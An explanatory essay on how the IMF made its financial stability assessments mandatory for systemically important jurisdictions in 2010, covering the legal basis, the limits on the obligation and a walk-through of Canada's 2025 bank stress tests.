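# Mandatory IMF financial stability assessments for systemically important jurisdictions since 2010

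## IMF surveillance and the voluntary assessments before 2010

Through the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank examine a country's banks, insurers and markets, the agencies that supervise them, and the arrangements for handling a financial crisis. For the program's first eleven years, governments took part only if they asked to. In September 2010 the IMF made the program's stability assessment mandatory at regular intervals for the 25 jurisdictions whose financial sectors it judged systemically important, meaning that their failure could seriously damage other countries. The list has since grown to 47 and includes the United States and China. This is a rare case of an international body regularly examining how the most powerful states oversee a risky industry at home, which makes it a possible model for assessing the states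 that lead in AI.

### The IMF and its surveillance

The Bretton Woods conference of 1944 created the IMF, which had 187 member countries by 2010. Each member pays a quota roughly in line with its weight in the world economy, and the quota determines most of its voting power. In 2010 the United States held about 17 percent of the votes and China under 4 percent. The Executive Board, which then had 24 directors, makes the day-to-day decisions. The five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom) each appointed one director, and the other members elected the remaining 19, most of whom represented a group of countries. The Managing Director, who heads the staff, chairs the Board. The Board seldom takes formal votes, and its public notices indicate how many directors held a view with words such as "some", "many" and "most". Directors chosen by the large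 financial powers therefore have a large say in whether the IMF examines those powers.

Under Article IV of its founding treaty, the IMF monitors the economic and financial policies of every member. This monitoring is called surveillance, and its main form is the Article IV consultation. A staff team visits the country, usually every year, to collect data and talk with officials (IMF 2010). The team then writes a report, the Executive Board discusses it, and the government receives a summary of the directors' views. Members must take part in the consultation but don't have to follow the advice.

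Unlike surveillance, IMF lending comes with conditions. A borrowing government agrees to a program of policies, and the IMF releases the money in instalments as the government carries them out. Iceland, Hungary and Ukraine all entered such arrangements in the autumn of 2008. A country that does not need the money is not subject to these conditions, and the largest financial powers have not needed it for decades. The IMF has only surveillance to work with in those countries, so it matters a good deal what surveillance can detect.

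### The program of 1999

In 1997, weaknesses in Thailand's financial system set off attacks on its currency, and the crisis spread quickly through East Asia. Ordinary Article IV consultations focused on budgets, interest rates and exchange rates, and were poorly suited to finding problems inside banks. In 1999, the IMF and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) as a pilot. When they reviewed it in 2000, they expected every country to join eventually, according to the history in the IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021).

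An assessment took much more work than a consultation. A first-time assessment required an average of 16 staff and consultants and nearly two missions of about 20 days each, according to the IMF and World Bank's *The Financial Sector Assessment Program After Ten Years* (2009). The team ran stress tests, which estimate what a severe shock would do to the banks, and often graded the country's rules against international codes (a standards assessment). In developing countries it also looked at areas such as insolvency law and lending to small firms. The government received a confidential memorandum. The IMF's Board received a stability report (formally the Financial System Stability Assessment, or FSSA), and the World Bank's Board received a separate paper on development. In advanced economies the IMF worked alone. *Financial Sector Assessment Program* (Goldsbrough, 2006), the report of the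 IMF's internal evaluation office, estimates that the average direct cost after 2003 was about $668,000, of which the IMF paid $438,000.

Legally, the voluntary assessments were technical assistance, which the IMF provides only at a member's request, as when it helps draft a banking statute or improve statistics. Twice a year the IMF listed the countries it most wanted to assess, but it could not send a team to any of them without an invitation.

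The assessments were also infrequent. The IMF and the World Bank first aimed to complete 24 a year, then cut the target to between 17 and 19 after 2003. At that pace, assessing every member once would take more than a decade. A review in 2005 set a target of about five years between a country's assessments, but the actual average was six years.

The Board knew the drawbacks of the voluntary rule and chose to keep it. The IMF reported that directors at the 2005 review agreed that voluntary participation gives a country greater "ownership" of the result. This argument is reasonable because the assessors cannot impose anything. Their findings change policy only if the government acts on them, and a government that asked for the assessment seems more likely to do so.

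### Why waiting for volunteers failed

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office examined the program in 2006 and found that voluntary participation conflicted with the program's purpose. The two Boards had told staff to give priority to systemically important countries, but no official list existed. The evaluators compiled their own list of 30 countries, each of which appeared in at least two of four existing groupings, including the G20 (19 large economies and the European Union).

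Six years into the program, about 20 to 25 percent of systemically important countries had never had an assessment, including the United States, China, and most of the emerging markets of South East Asia. The office attributed the gaps mainly to reluctant governments, since staff had been willing to postpone other assessments to fit in a large country at short notice.

The evaluators worried less about countries that had not volunteered for an assessment than about those that had volunteered once and would not do so again. Of the 11 countries that had received an update since the pilot, only Colombia, Peru and Hungary were on the evaluators' list of thirty. Many governments were unwilling to request a second assessment, at least until all the major economies had been through a first, so the absence of even one major economy gave other countries a reason to wait.

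When planning assessments, IMF staff tended to leave reluctant countries off the priority lists, so they rarely faced the hard choices the lists were supposed to force.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office set out three options: keep the existing system, make assessments mandatory, or keep them voluntary with stronger incentives. It preferred the third because assessments had worked better where the authorities "owned" them. Under this option, management would tell the Board which countries most needed an assessment, whether or not they had volunteered, and would propose closer scrutiny in the Article IV consultation for vulnerable countries that did not volunteer. The Office added that the Board should consider a more mandatory approach if coverage still fell well short after several years.

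The financial crisis began before those several years were up, in the American mortgage market, inside the largest financial system that had never had an assessment. The IMF did consult with the United States every year. Its *2008 Article IV Consultation with the United States of America, Concluding Statement* (2008), dated 19 June, less than three months before Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, opened with the staff team's judgment that the slowdown had been "less than feared" and that recovery should begin the next year.

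There are reasons to doubt that an assessment would have done better. Larry Promisel, an outside consultant, reviewed the program's record in the crisis for the IMF and World Bank. He noted that the United States, China and Indonesia had not been assessed, but his sample also included Ireland and Spain, whose stability reports dated from 2006, and Iceland, whose report staff issued in August 2008, three months before the country's IMF loan. He found that the assessments had mostly covered the right topics, but often without enough depth or candor, and that they rarely considered shocks from abroad. Making assessments mandatory would not correct these weaknesses or make governments act on the findings. The IMF and World Bank noted that some governments had heard the right warning and done nothing about it.

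The crisis does support a narrower complaint, that the assessments covered too few countries and were too old. By August 2009 only four of the G20's 19 countries (Canada, Mexico, Russia and South Africa) had had an update. The United Kingdom's one assessment dated from fiscal year 2003, some four years before the run on the bank Northern Rock. Whatever the quality of the assessments, the IMF was not getting to carry them out on the financial systems its own Boards most wanted assessed.

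### When the United States and China came in

The United States committed to an assessment at its 2006 Article IV review, the same year as the evaluation, according to a US Treasury statement that the financial news site Mondo Visione reprinted. The commitment had no deadline, and the first assessment mission did not begin until 14 October 2009, more than three years later and after the financial crisis had struck.

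A second mission ended on 12 March 2010. On 14 May, at the request of the US authorities, the IMF (2010) released seven standards assessments and four technical notes ahead of the main document. The IMF's *United States Financial System Stability Assessment* (2010), the country's first stability report, is dated 9 July and was published on 30 July.

According to the IMF's *Transcript of a Press Briefing* (2010), Christopher Towe, who led the team, told reporters that the United States was the last G7 country to take part. He praised the team's access, which included meetings with the Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the heads of all the supervisory agencies. The team did not see confidential data on individual banks, because the regulators did not think they had the authority to share it, so it used published figures for its analysis. Towe thought American disclosure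 was good enough to make this workable. The lack of confidential data was still a notable limit on an examination of the system where the crisis had begun, and the government had been unable to remove it despite being willing to cooperate.

China had volunteered for an assessment by November 2008, when it joined the other G20 members in a collective commitment. In August 2009 the IMF and the World Bank listed China's assessment as in preparation and planned for fiscal year 2010. The IMF published China's first stability report in November 2011, more than a year after the Board had changed the rule. The United States, by contrast, went through its entire first assessment as a volunteer.

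### From the G20 promise to the proposal of August 2010

The G20 leaders made the collective promise at their first summit, held in Washington two months after Lehman's failure. In the action plan attached to their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), "all G-20 members commit to undertake a Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) report". The United States had already made this commitment. The plan listed it among the "medium-term actions" and set no deadline, and a country could satisfy it with a single report.

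The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that the G20 set up in 2009 to coordinate financial rules. In January 2010 its members pledged to have an FSAP assessment every five years, where previously there had been no set interval. They made this political pledge to one another, not to the IMF, and the FSAP remained technical assistance.

The IMF's Board moved more slowly. On 21 September 2009 directors reviewed ten years of the FSAP and divided it into modules. The IMF would be responsible for a stability module, covering risks, oversight and crisis safety nets, and the World Bank for a development module, covering areas such as access to banking and the growth of local capital markets. Joint missions to developing countries would continue, but each institution could now also run its own module separately. The stated purpose was flexibility,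 since a stability module alone is cheaper and can be repeated more often. The split also made it easier to treat stability assessments as surveillance. The old FSAP was too broad for that, because nobody could argue that Article IV obliges a country to let the IMF study its small-business lending. A module confined to financial stability was much closer to what the IMF already had a duty to monitor, though the Board did not yet want to draw that conclusion.

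At the same meeting, the IMF (2009) reported, directors acknowledged the tension in using voluntary assessments to inform mandatory surveillance. Most still wanted participation to stay voluntary, again citing country ownership, as well as limited resources. Only "some" favored making the assessments part of surveillance. This was a year after Lehman Brothers collapsed, so the shock of the crisis was not enough by itself to change the majority's view.

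The question came back within months as part of a review of the IMF's whole mandate, which its ministerial committee had requested. A staff paper from the IMF (2010) opened the debate on 22 January 2010, offering ideas but no firm proposals. The IMF recorded that at the Board's first discussion in February, some directors warned against new obligations that could infringe national sovereignty.

On 16 April, most directors now "supported, or could go along with" making the stability module a mandatory part of surveillance for members with systemically important financial systems, according to the IMF. A number still wanted it to be voluntary. The agreement was in principle, and directors asked for further work on how to select the countries and what the assessments would cost.

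The two meetings were seven months apart, and the notices do not explain the change. Part of the reason is probably that a mandatory rule would add little to what most of the likely candidates had already accepted, since the G20 members had promised an assessment and the FSB members had promised one every five years. The American missions had also finished in March, so other governments could no longer use the excuse they had given the evaluators in 2006. And the proposal applied only to countries with systemically important financial sectors, which excluded most of the membership.

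On 27 August 2010, four weeks after the American report came out, IMF staff sent the Board a full proposal, *Integrating Stability Assessments Under the Financial Sector Assessment Program into Article IV* (2010). Staff presented the proposal as a more risk-based way to carry out surveillance already within the IMF's mandate. The Board put it on the agenda for 21 September.

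## What "mandatory" means in the 2010 decision

The Executive Board adopted the proposal on 21 September 2010 as Decision No. 14736. Six days later the IMF (2010) announced that stability assessments were now "mandatory" for the 25 jurisdictions on its list. The word means only that a listed member has to discuss its financial sector with IMF staff at regular intervals. The member does not have to publish the result, follow the advice or hand over data on individual banks, and it can miss the deadline without breaking any rule.

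### The text of the decision

The Board amended the decision in December 2013 and May 2021, and the current text has ten paragraphs. According to the opening paragraphs, the financial policies of members with systemically important financial sectors deserve "heightened scrutiny" because trouble in those sectors is likely to cause especially disruptive exchange rate movements. Under paragraph 4, the Managing Director identifies these members in consultation with the Board, based on the size and interconnectedness of their financial sectors. This does not require a member's consent, and the text contains no appeal procedure.

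Under paragraph 5, a listed member "shall engage" in a stability assessment. The member must consult with the IMF, and its authorities must make themselves available to discuss a set list of topics with IMF staff (broadly, the risks to stability, the quality of oversight and the arrangements for a crisis). The duty is therefore only to consult and discuss, and nothing in the paragraph entitles the staff to enter a bank, read a supervisor's files or test a bank's books, as a country's own bank examiners normally can.

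The staff then summarize their findings in a stability report, which the Board normally discusses together with that year's Article IV report.

The amendments widened the decision without changing the duty to engage. According to the IMF's summary, the 2010 version covered three topics, all about the member's own financial system. In 2013 the Board added a fourth, the effects of a member's financial policies on other countries. In 2021 it created the ten-year tier and added a paragraph on members that have handed financial policy to a supranational body.

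### The deadline

The IMF counts five years, or ten for a member in the ten-year tier, from the date it listed the member or the date the Board last discussed a stability report on it, whichever is later. The next report is due by the deadline for completing the first Article IV consultation after that period ends.

For a member with a yearly consultation, "every five years" means anything from five to six years, because the next stability report is due by the first consultation deadline after the fifth anniversary of the Board's discussion of the last one. Suppose the Board discusses a country's report on 1 March 2020, and the IMF has to complete its yearly consultation with that country by 30 June. The fifth anniversary is 1 March 2025, so the next report is due by 30 June 2025. If the consultation deadline were 31 January instead, the next report would be due by 31 January 2026, almost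 six years after the previous one.

The deadline is also much less binding than the duty to engage. A member "shall" engage, but it "will be expected" that the Board discusses the report by the deadline. The IMF's Legal Department had explained the difference in February 2010, in the legal companion to the IMF's *The Fund's Mandate* (2010). All the time limits the Board had set for consultations until then were "expectations", which a member could miss without legal consequences. The lawyers added that the Board had the authority to make a missed date grounds for finding a member in breach of its obligations, but seven months later the Board chose the weaker wording.

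The IMF's own conduct shows that an expectation is only weakly binding. Under paragraph 10, the IMF is "expected" to review the decision at least every five years. After the December 2013 review, the next came in May 2021, nearly two and a half years late. The IMF recorded only that a few directors recalled the requirement.

### Three years or five

*The IMF and Its Mandate* (Towe 2024), a background paper for the IMF's evaluation office, recounts that IMF staff proposed an assessment every three years to catch new risks early. The Board settled on every five years. Towe, who had led the first US assessment, attributes this to limited resources and the wish of some major shareholders to keep to the FSB's timetable.

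By the day of the decision, the Managing Director was proposing no more than five years between assessments. According to the notice the IMF (2010) issued afterwards, most directors supported this or were willing to accept it, and many pointed out that it matched what the FSB's members had already promised one another. A number of directors would have preferred three years.

The worry about resources was serious. With 25 jurisdictions on the list, a three-year cycle would have required eight or nine mandatory assessments a year, compared with five on a five-year cycle, and directors did not want the new rule to crowd out voluntary assessments elsewhere. But the outcome also suited the FSB members that were about to be examined. Assessments at the time were six to seven years apart on average, so a limit of five years with up to a year's grace was a modest tightening for countries that already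 took part, though it mattered more for those that had been staying away.

As a small concession to those who wanted a three-year interval, the Managing Director may encourage a listed member to have its next assessment after three to five years. The Managing Director must first consider the date of the last assessment, any changes in the country's laws or financial sector, and the demands on staff. The member may decline. Towe notes that staff did not reopen the question when the Board revised the decision in 2013.

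### The argument that nothing in it is new

Under paragraph 3, the decision "does not impose new obligations on members". The whole scheme depended on this because creating new obligations would have required amending the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement. An amendment needs the acceptance of three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, with about 17 percent, could have blocked it alone. An ordinary Board decision needs only a majority of the votes cast. The overview part of the IMF's *The Fund's Mandate* (2010), which opened the debate that January, had described amendment as "politically taxing" and argued that most of the reforms staff had in mind could do without it.

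The argument starts from members' existing duties. Article IV, Section 1 obliges every member to collaborate with the IMF and other members to promote a stable system of exchange rates. Two of the specific duties that follow concern domestic policy. A member must "endeavor" to direct its economic and financial policies toward orderly growth with reasonable price stability, and "seek" to promote stability by fostering orderly economic and financial conditions. Both duties date from 1978, when the amended treaty allowed members to let their currencies float.

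The text makes this clear, but the duties are weak. The IMF Legal Department's *Article IV of the Fund's Articles of Agreement* (2006) described the first as "particularly weak" and the second as "very soft", because governments had not wanted to give up much sovereignty over domestic policy. A member satisfies them by making an honest effort. They give the IMF something to check, which is all the argument requires, but they could hardly support a demand for particular banking rules.

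The next claim is that financial policies affect the stability these duties protect. After the crises in Thailand in 1997 and at Lehman Brothers in 2008, this was hard to dispute in general. But it leaves a gap, because the IMF's authority over domestic finance is derivative. It covers a country's banks only so far as they might disturb exchange rates or the balance of payments (the record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world), which is why IMF staff called financial scrutiny a "second order activity". As an example, they described American banks responding to a domestic policy by borrowing less in Western Europe and lending less in Eastern Europe. This harms Eastern Europe but may not affect the stability of the United States or its balance of payments. Under the rules then in force, staff could not take up such an effect in an Article IV consultation with the United States.

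The IMF lists a financial sector because of the harm it could do to other countries, but the 2010 legal case was weakest on that harm and sound on the damage a country might do to itself. The 2013 amendment fixed part of this problem by also basing the assessments on Article IV, Section 3(a), under which the IMF oversees the international monetary system. Staff may now discuss the harm done abroad and suggest other policies, but a member whose own system is stable still has no duty to adopt them. The IMF's lawyers wrote in 2010 that imposing such a duty would require a treaty amendment and "a significant surrender of national sovereignty".

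The argument also depends on members having a duty to consult the IMF about financial policy, and this step required the most interpretation by the lawyers. The treaty's explicit duty to consult, in Section 3(b), covers only exchange rate policies. For domestic policies, the Legal Department derives the duty from the general promise to collaborate. In its 2006 paper, it reasoned that this promise is broader than the specific duties listed after it, because the words "in particular" introduce them, and that the IMF can rely on the promise to require further actions as circumstances change.

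A skeptic could answer that the treaty's drafters could have written a broader duty to consult but wrote one only for exchange rates. They also reserved "firm surveillance" for exchange rate policies, and the IMF's own lawyers explain that phrase as heightened scrutiny. The 2010 decision extends heightened scrutiny to financial policies, which the treaty does not do. Governments' past practice is better evidence for the IMF's position, because lawyers consider the parties' practice when they interpret a treaty. For three decades, governments had attended consultations that covered budgets, interest rates and banks, and had treated attendance as a duty of membership.

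Members must consult with the IMF, and the Articles leave the IMF wide latitude over the form of a consultation. If it may send a small team every year to ask about the banks, it may also send a larger, more specialized one every five years. The IMF said in its 2021 review of the program that a mandatory assessment applies the existing obligation to consult and so adds no new legal obligation.

On 20 September 2010 a government could turn down an assessment without breaching any obligation, because the program was technical assistance. Two days later a listed government could no longer do so, which makes the duty look new. The IMF's answer is that the duty always existed and the Board only made its content more specific. This seems right for the 2010 decision, because the added content was more of what members already did, which was to meet IMF staff and answer questions. The same reasoning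 would not justify demanding something that another article of the treaty expressly lets members withhold.

The decision also had to be legally consistent with the IMF's duty to treat its members uniformly, because it made assessments mandatory for only 25 jurisdictions. According to Towe, staff argued that the IMF may distinguish between members if its criteria are relevant to the treaty provision it is applying. Size and interconnectedness meet that test fairly easily, because they affect how much one country's crisis would destabilize others.

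The IMF reported that most Board directors found the decision consistent with the existing mandate for surveillance, while some wanted an early and broader discussion of that mandate, especially on financial stability. In the first debate that February, according to the IMF's annual report, some directors had warned against overstretching the Articles, and others had favored making the reforms that the treaty already allowed and amending it later if necessary. Directors in either group could have asked for the broader discussion in September, the first because they doubted what the Board was doing and the second because they wanted it to do more.

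The wider debate led to another Board decision, the Integrated Surveillance Decision of July 2012. The IMF announced that this decision also left members' obligations unchanged, because only an amendment of the Articles could change them. The mandatory assessments still rest on the 2010 interpretation.

### What a listed member can still refuse

Directors deliberately kept standards assessments voluntary, so a member may refuse the formal, graded check against the international code. The IMF team must still judge how effective the country's supervision is, because the decision includes this among the mandatory topics. The IMF's press release even described this judgment as an evaluation against international standards.

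Publication also needs the government's consent. The decision provides only for a report to the Executive Board, and the IMF's transparency policy presumes publication but does not require it. The policy also allows market-sensitive passages to be deleted from published reports. If a government withholds its report, all the Board's directors, who together represent the entire IMF membership, still read it. Withholding the report therefore keeps it from the country's own press, parliament and investors more than from other governments.

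The IMF's lawyers distinguish between what the IMF requires under the duty to collaborate and what it recommends. A government that ignores a recommendation does not breach that duty. The policy proposals in a stability report are recommendations, and the 2013 amendment refers only to suggesting alternative policies. Since the 2021 review, the reports have also had a short section for the authorities' views, where a government can record its disagreement.

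The most serious limit is on data. Article VIII, Section 5 obliges members to supply the information the IMF needs for its work, but not "in such detail that the affairs of individuals or corporations are disclosed". A good stress test needs that detail, starting with what each large bank has lent and how it has funded itself. American law is stricter still, because under the Bretton Woods Agreements Act of 1945 the president can compel anyone to provide data the IMF has requested under this article, but may not pass them on in a form that discloses any person's affairs.

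IMF staff had complained about the exception in January 2010. They wrote that a few dozen large and complex institutions made up "the basic plumbing of global finance" and that the IMF had no authority to require confidential data on them. They thought an amendment was unlikely to win broad support and proposed voluntary agreements with regulators, which the same article permits.

Relying on consent for data has worked better than the treaty text would suggest. The IMF reported that by 2021 virtually all national authorities were sharing confidential supervisory data for bank stress tests. Records of individual transactions remained hard to get, as did the data on the largest global banks collected by the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. Some teams got around this by using shared code with officials who had access to the data, so the IMF did not need to see the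 figures. All of this cooperation is legally voluntary, so a listed member could go back to offering only published figures, as the United States did in its first assessment, and still meet its obligations.

### If a member refused

A government that postpones its assessment by a year has missed an expectation but has not breached an obligation. A government that announces it will never take part, and whose officials refuse to meet the assessment team, has violated paragraph 5 and, on the IMF's reading, Article IV. It is harder to classify a government that always agrees in principle but keeps asking for another year, because the decision sets no point at which delay becomes refusal. Only a binding time limit would have set that point, and the Board chose not to adopt one.

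Under Article XXVI of the treaty, the IMF can penalize a member that fails to fulfill its obligations. It can first declare the member ineligible to borrow from the IMF's general resources. If the failure continues, a 70 percent majority of the votes can suspend the member's voting rights, and governors with 85 percent of the votes can eventually force it to withdraw. Losing borrowing rights means little to the states at the top of the list, which do not borrow. The United States has enough votes to block its own expulsion. China would have needed allies to do so, though the other members seem very unlikely to have expelled the world's second-largest economy for missing an assessment.

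Milder pressure is more realistic. The IMF holds that it cannot complete an Article IV consultation without an opportunity to assess the core policies within its mandate. If a country refused the stability assessment outright, its yearly consultation could therefore go unfinished, and investors and other governments would notice.

The IMF has punished members, chiefly over data. Czechoslovakia had to leave at the end of 1954 after failing to supply economic information. In February 2013 the Board censured Argentina for inaccurate inflation and output figures, and it lifted the censure in 2016. The IMF has not publicly declared any member in breach over a stability assessment. By early 2014, according to *IMF Broadens Financial Surveillance*, 24 of the original 25 jurisdictions had undergone their assessments or soon would, and the IMF announced no measures over the remaining one.

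A reluctant government can no longer avoid an assessment just by not inviting the IMF. The IMF now routinely proposes dates, and a government that does not want a team has to say so and explain why to a Board on which the other members sit. This puts some pressure on a state that cares about its standing as a financial center, though much less than the word "mandatory" implies.

### Hong Kong and the euro area

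Hong Kong was on the first list although it is not a member of the IMF. It runs its own currency and supervises its own banks, and in 2010 it was one of four territories with which the IMF held separate Article IV discussions. China bears the treaty obligations, because a government that joins the IMF accepts them for its territories as well. Paragraph 5 therefore places the duty to engage on "the member". Hong Kong's officials meet the IMF team, but if they refused, China would be responsible and could not defend itself by citing Hong Kong's autonomy.

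The decision mentions territories only in the paragraph on deadlines, which treats them slightly more leniently. China's stability report is due by the date the IMF is supposed to complete the consultation, while Hong Kong's is due by the date the Board actually completes its discussion of the territory. A delay in that discussion therefore also delays the deadline for Hong Kong's report.

The euro area posed a harder problem because supervisory power moved after the Board wrote the rule. In 2010 staff treated each euro country as a separate case, partly because, they said, national authorities still had considerable independence in financial policy. They noted that this treatment might need to be reviewed as integration advanced. In November 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the largest banks through the Single Supervisory Mechanism, and a parallel body for winding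 up failing banks followed. An IMF team in Paris or Frankfurt could still question the national authorities, but decisions about the biggest banks now lay with institutions that are not IMF members and have no obligations to it.

For some years the IMF assessed the euro area bodies on a voluntary basis. The 2021 amendment gave these assessments a legal basis in the obligations of member governments. The IMF reasons that a member remains responsible for its obligations even when it has delegated the policy to another body. France, for example, must ensure that the IMF can discuss French bank supervision with whoever carries it out, because the IMF cannot otherwise complete its consultation with France. Under the new paragraph 9, staff conduct one assessment with the euro area bodies, at the shortest interval that applies to any of the listed members concerned, and the resulting report forms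 part of the report on each of those members. National assessments continue alongside it, because governments have kept considerable authority over smaller banks, other financial firms and markets.

Under the decision, a listed member "shall engage" and, in paragraph 9, IMF staff "will conduct" the assessment, but the European Central Bank has no duty. If the bank refused to admit the IMF team, the IMF could complain only to the governments, and European Union law forbids them to give the bank instructions. France could then be in breach because of a refusal it had no lawful way to reverse. The euro area bodies were already taking part before the clause was written, so the question has not yet arisen.

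## What a stability assessment examines

A stability assessment covers risks, oversight and crisis safety nets, which IMF staff call its three pillars. To assess risks, staff run stress tests on the country's banks and other financial firms. For oversight, they judge whether the regulators have the powers, people and independence to keep those firms sound. For safety nets, they check who would repay depositors if a large firm failed anyway, who would wind the firm up, and whether the central bank could lend to the others. Staff need all three because a stress test covers the banks as they stand on one date, while the quality of supervision affects their condition by the next assessment.

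Canada, which has been on the list since 2010, went through its latest assessment in 2024 and 2025. Its financial firms hold assets worth 756 percent of GDP, according to the IMF's stability report, *Canada* (2025). Six banks own 94 percent of the banking sector's assets, but non-bank firms such as pension funds, insurers and investment funds account for about 65 percent of the whole financial system. Household debt relative to GDP is the highest in the G7, and house prices rose nearly 60 percent between 2020 and 2022, so mortgages were an obvious worry.

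### From scoping to the Executive Board

An assessment starts with scoping, when staff choose which risks to study. The IMF requires them to write an internal note summarizing what recent Article IV consultations found about the financial sector. They also draw up a risk assessment matrix, a table of the main threats to the country, how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Canada's matrix listed three threats with a high likelihood (trade shocks, a deeper split of the world economy into rival blocs, and cyberattacks) and four with a medium likelihood (regional conflicts, tighter financial conditions, climate change, and a fall in house prices).

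The matrix also guides the choice of method. In Canada, the team based its stress test scenario on the trade risks. A cyberattack is hard to express as a fall in GDP, so the team covered that risk by reviewing the regulators' rules and incident plans. Assessments leave out some risks to individual firms, including fraud and legal trouble.

Canada's assessment took about 13 months, starting with a remote scoping mission in June 2024. The team held further missions in October and November 2024 and in February 2025, meeting the governor of the Bank of Canada, the heads of the federal and provincial regulators, and people from banks and auditing firms. It discussed its findings with the authorities at the end of the February mission and completed the stability report on 1 July. The IMF (2025) announced that the Executive Board had concluded the assessment on 18 July without a formal discussion,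 under a procedure the Board uses when it agrees that a proposal needs no meeting.

The detailed workings are in technical notes, which staff write alongside the stability report. The note on systemic risk analysis, the IMF's *Canada* (2025), is dated 28 July, ten days after the Board had finished considering the assessment. Another note, on the oversight of systemic risk, the IMF's *Canada* (2026), followed a year later. Directors therefore relied on the summary report, without the final version of the note behind its main numbers. This was probably harmless for a country with good results. But the Board is where other governments can question an assessment, and in Canada's case they did not do so in a meeting.

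### How a bank stress test works

With a solvency stress test, staff estimate how much capital the banks would have left after a severe recession. Capital is the shareholders' money in a bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators divide it by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. The result is the capital ratio. (The figures below use the strictest version, which counts only the highest-quality capital.)

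Staff begin with an adverse scenario, a path for GDP, unemployment, interest rates and asset prices over several years that is much worse than the official forecast. They use statistical models to turn this path into default rates for each type of loan. For loans that borrowers are still repaying, the expected loss is

loss = probability of default × share lost after a default × amount lent.

The share lost depends on what the bank can recover. For mortgages, the Canada team linked it to house prices:

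share lost = 1 − (1 − initial share lost) × (new house price ÷ initial house price).

If a bank would lose 20 percent of a defaulted mortgage today, a 25 percent fall in house prices would double that loss to 40 percent (1 − 0.80 × 0.75), before any increase in the number of defaults.

Staff then add the bank's income, subtract its loan losses, running costs, taxes and dividends, and recalculate its risk-weighted assets, which usually grow in a recession because borrowers become less likely to repay. Finally, they compare the new ratio with a threshold.

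In an invented example, a bank has $1,000 million of loans, $600 million of risk-weighted assets and $72 million of capital, so its capital ratio is 12 percent. In the adverse scenario, 6 percent of its loans default and it loses 40 percent of each, or $24 million in total. It earns $9 million after costs over the same period, so its capital falls to $57 million. Its risk-weighted assets rise to $620 million. The new ratio is 57 ÷ 620, or 9.2 percent, which is above a threshold of 8 percent. If 9 percent of the loans defaulted, the loss would be $36 million and the ratio 7.3 percent, and the bank would need another $4.6 million of capital to reach the threshold.

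A national supervisor can run the same calculation and order a weak bank to raise capital. The IMF uses it to look for weaknesses in the whole system and recommend measures against them. The charts of Canada's results by institution identify the banks only by number.

### Canada's result

For its adverse scenario, the Canada team assumed trade wars, broken supply chains and restrictions on investment and migration. Canadian GDP shrinks by 4.8 percent over two years, unemployment rises to 9.6 percent, share prices fall by 33 percent and house prices by 25 percent. Interest rates rise at first because the disruption raises inflation. Some of this had started to happen before the team finished, and the April 2025 forecasts were worse than its baseline. But those forecasts, and the Bank of Canada's estimates of the effects of reciprocal 25 percent tariffs, were still far milder than the adverse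 scenario.

The team tested seven lenders, the six big banks and Desjardins, a cooperative group in Québec. The technical note breaks down the change in their combined capital ratio over three years, in percentage points (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding):

| | Baseline | Adverse scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio in 2024 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Net interest income | +12.1 | +11.6 |
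| Fees and other non-interest income | +9.3 | +8.6 |
| Running costs | −14.6 | −14.8 |
| Loan losses | −2.1 | −5.8 |
| Taxes | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Dividends | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| Change in risk-weighted assets | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| Other | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Capital ratio in 2027 | 15.7 | 11.5 |

Loan losses nearly triple in the adverse scenario, but the banks' income after running costs, about 5.4 points, covers almost all of them. All seven banks stay above the legal minimum of 4.5 percent and above 8 percent, the level below which they would face limits on dividends. If nothing else changed, loan losses would have to be about 60 percent higher than the team estimated to bring the combined ratio down to 8 percent.

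That is a comfortable margin, but it depends on the estimated default rates, which may be too low. In the adverse scenario, the probability of default reaches only 0.9 percent for uninsured mortgages and 1.4 percent for insured ones, even with unemployment near 10 percent. Canada has never had a severe housing crash, and the IMF acknowledges that models built on its history may miss how quickly defaults can multiply in one. The data on company loans excluded those under 10 million Canadian dollars, which may also have made the estimates too low, because bankruptcies had surged among small firms.

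The team partly dealt with this by repeating the test with the most pessimistic of its models for every type of loan. The combined ratio fell to 9.8 percent. In a separate test, which added losses on the banks' bonds and assumed that none of their hedges worked, it fell to 10.4 percent. All seven lenders stayed above 8 percent in both tests. The Bank of Canada also ran the scenario through its own models and got broadly comparable results. This is a good check on the IMF's method but a weaker check on the data, because the Bank had reconstructed the default history that the team used for company loans.

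The Canadian authorities also described the scenarios as "agreed upon", so the country being assessed had some say in how hard the test was. A government with more to hide could use that influence to seek an easier test. There is little sign that Canada did, since the assumed recession was very deep by its historical standards.

### Liquidity, contagion and non-bank firms

A bank with plenty of capital can still fail if its depositors and lenders all want their money at once. To test for this, staff assume that they withdraw a set share of each kind of funding and that the bank has to sell its liquid assets at a discount. Staff then compare the cash the bank can raise with the cash it has to pay out. The team for Canada based its assumptions partly on real bank runs, such as the run on Washington Mutual, which lost 8.5 percent of its deposits in ten days in September 2008.

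In October 2024 the seven lenders held liquid assets worth 136 percent of the cash they would need in a standard 30-day crisis. The team recalculated this figure under 12 combinations of withdrawals and discounts. It stayed above 100 percent when households withdrew their savings but dropped somewhat below when companies and financial institutions pulled out large sums, and four of the seven lenders fell short in at least one of these cases. The team then tracked cash flows over three months in 20 increasingly harsh scenarios. The lenders as a group ran short only in the worst three. In the very worst, they were short by 237 billion Canadian dollars, or 12 percent of the cash they could raise at the start, which the IMF called moderate for such an extreme scenario. The calculation left out emergency loans from the central bank, which real banks would request long before that point.

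To study contagion, the team used a computer model in which each big bank failed in turn. Banks that had lent to the failed bank lost 40 percent of what they had lent, or all of it in a harsher version. Banks that had borrowed from it lost that funding, could not replace about a third of it, and had to sell assets at low prices. If these losses used up another bank's capital, that bank failed too and the calculation was run again. The average loss was about 5 percent of the other banks' capital, which they could easily absorb. But the model covers only direct links, such as loans between banks, so it cannot capture a panic in which depositors leave a healthy bank because a similar one has failed. The team found greater danger in banks' links with the rest of the economy and with other countries, above all the United States.

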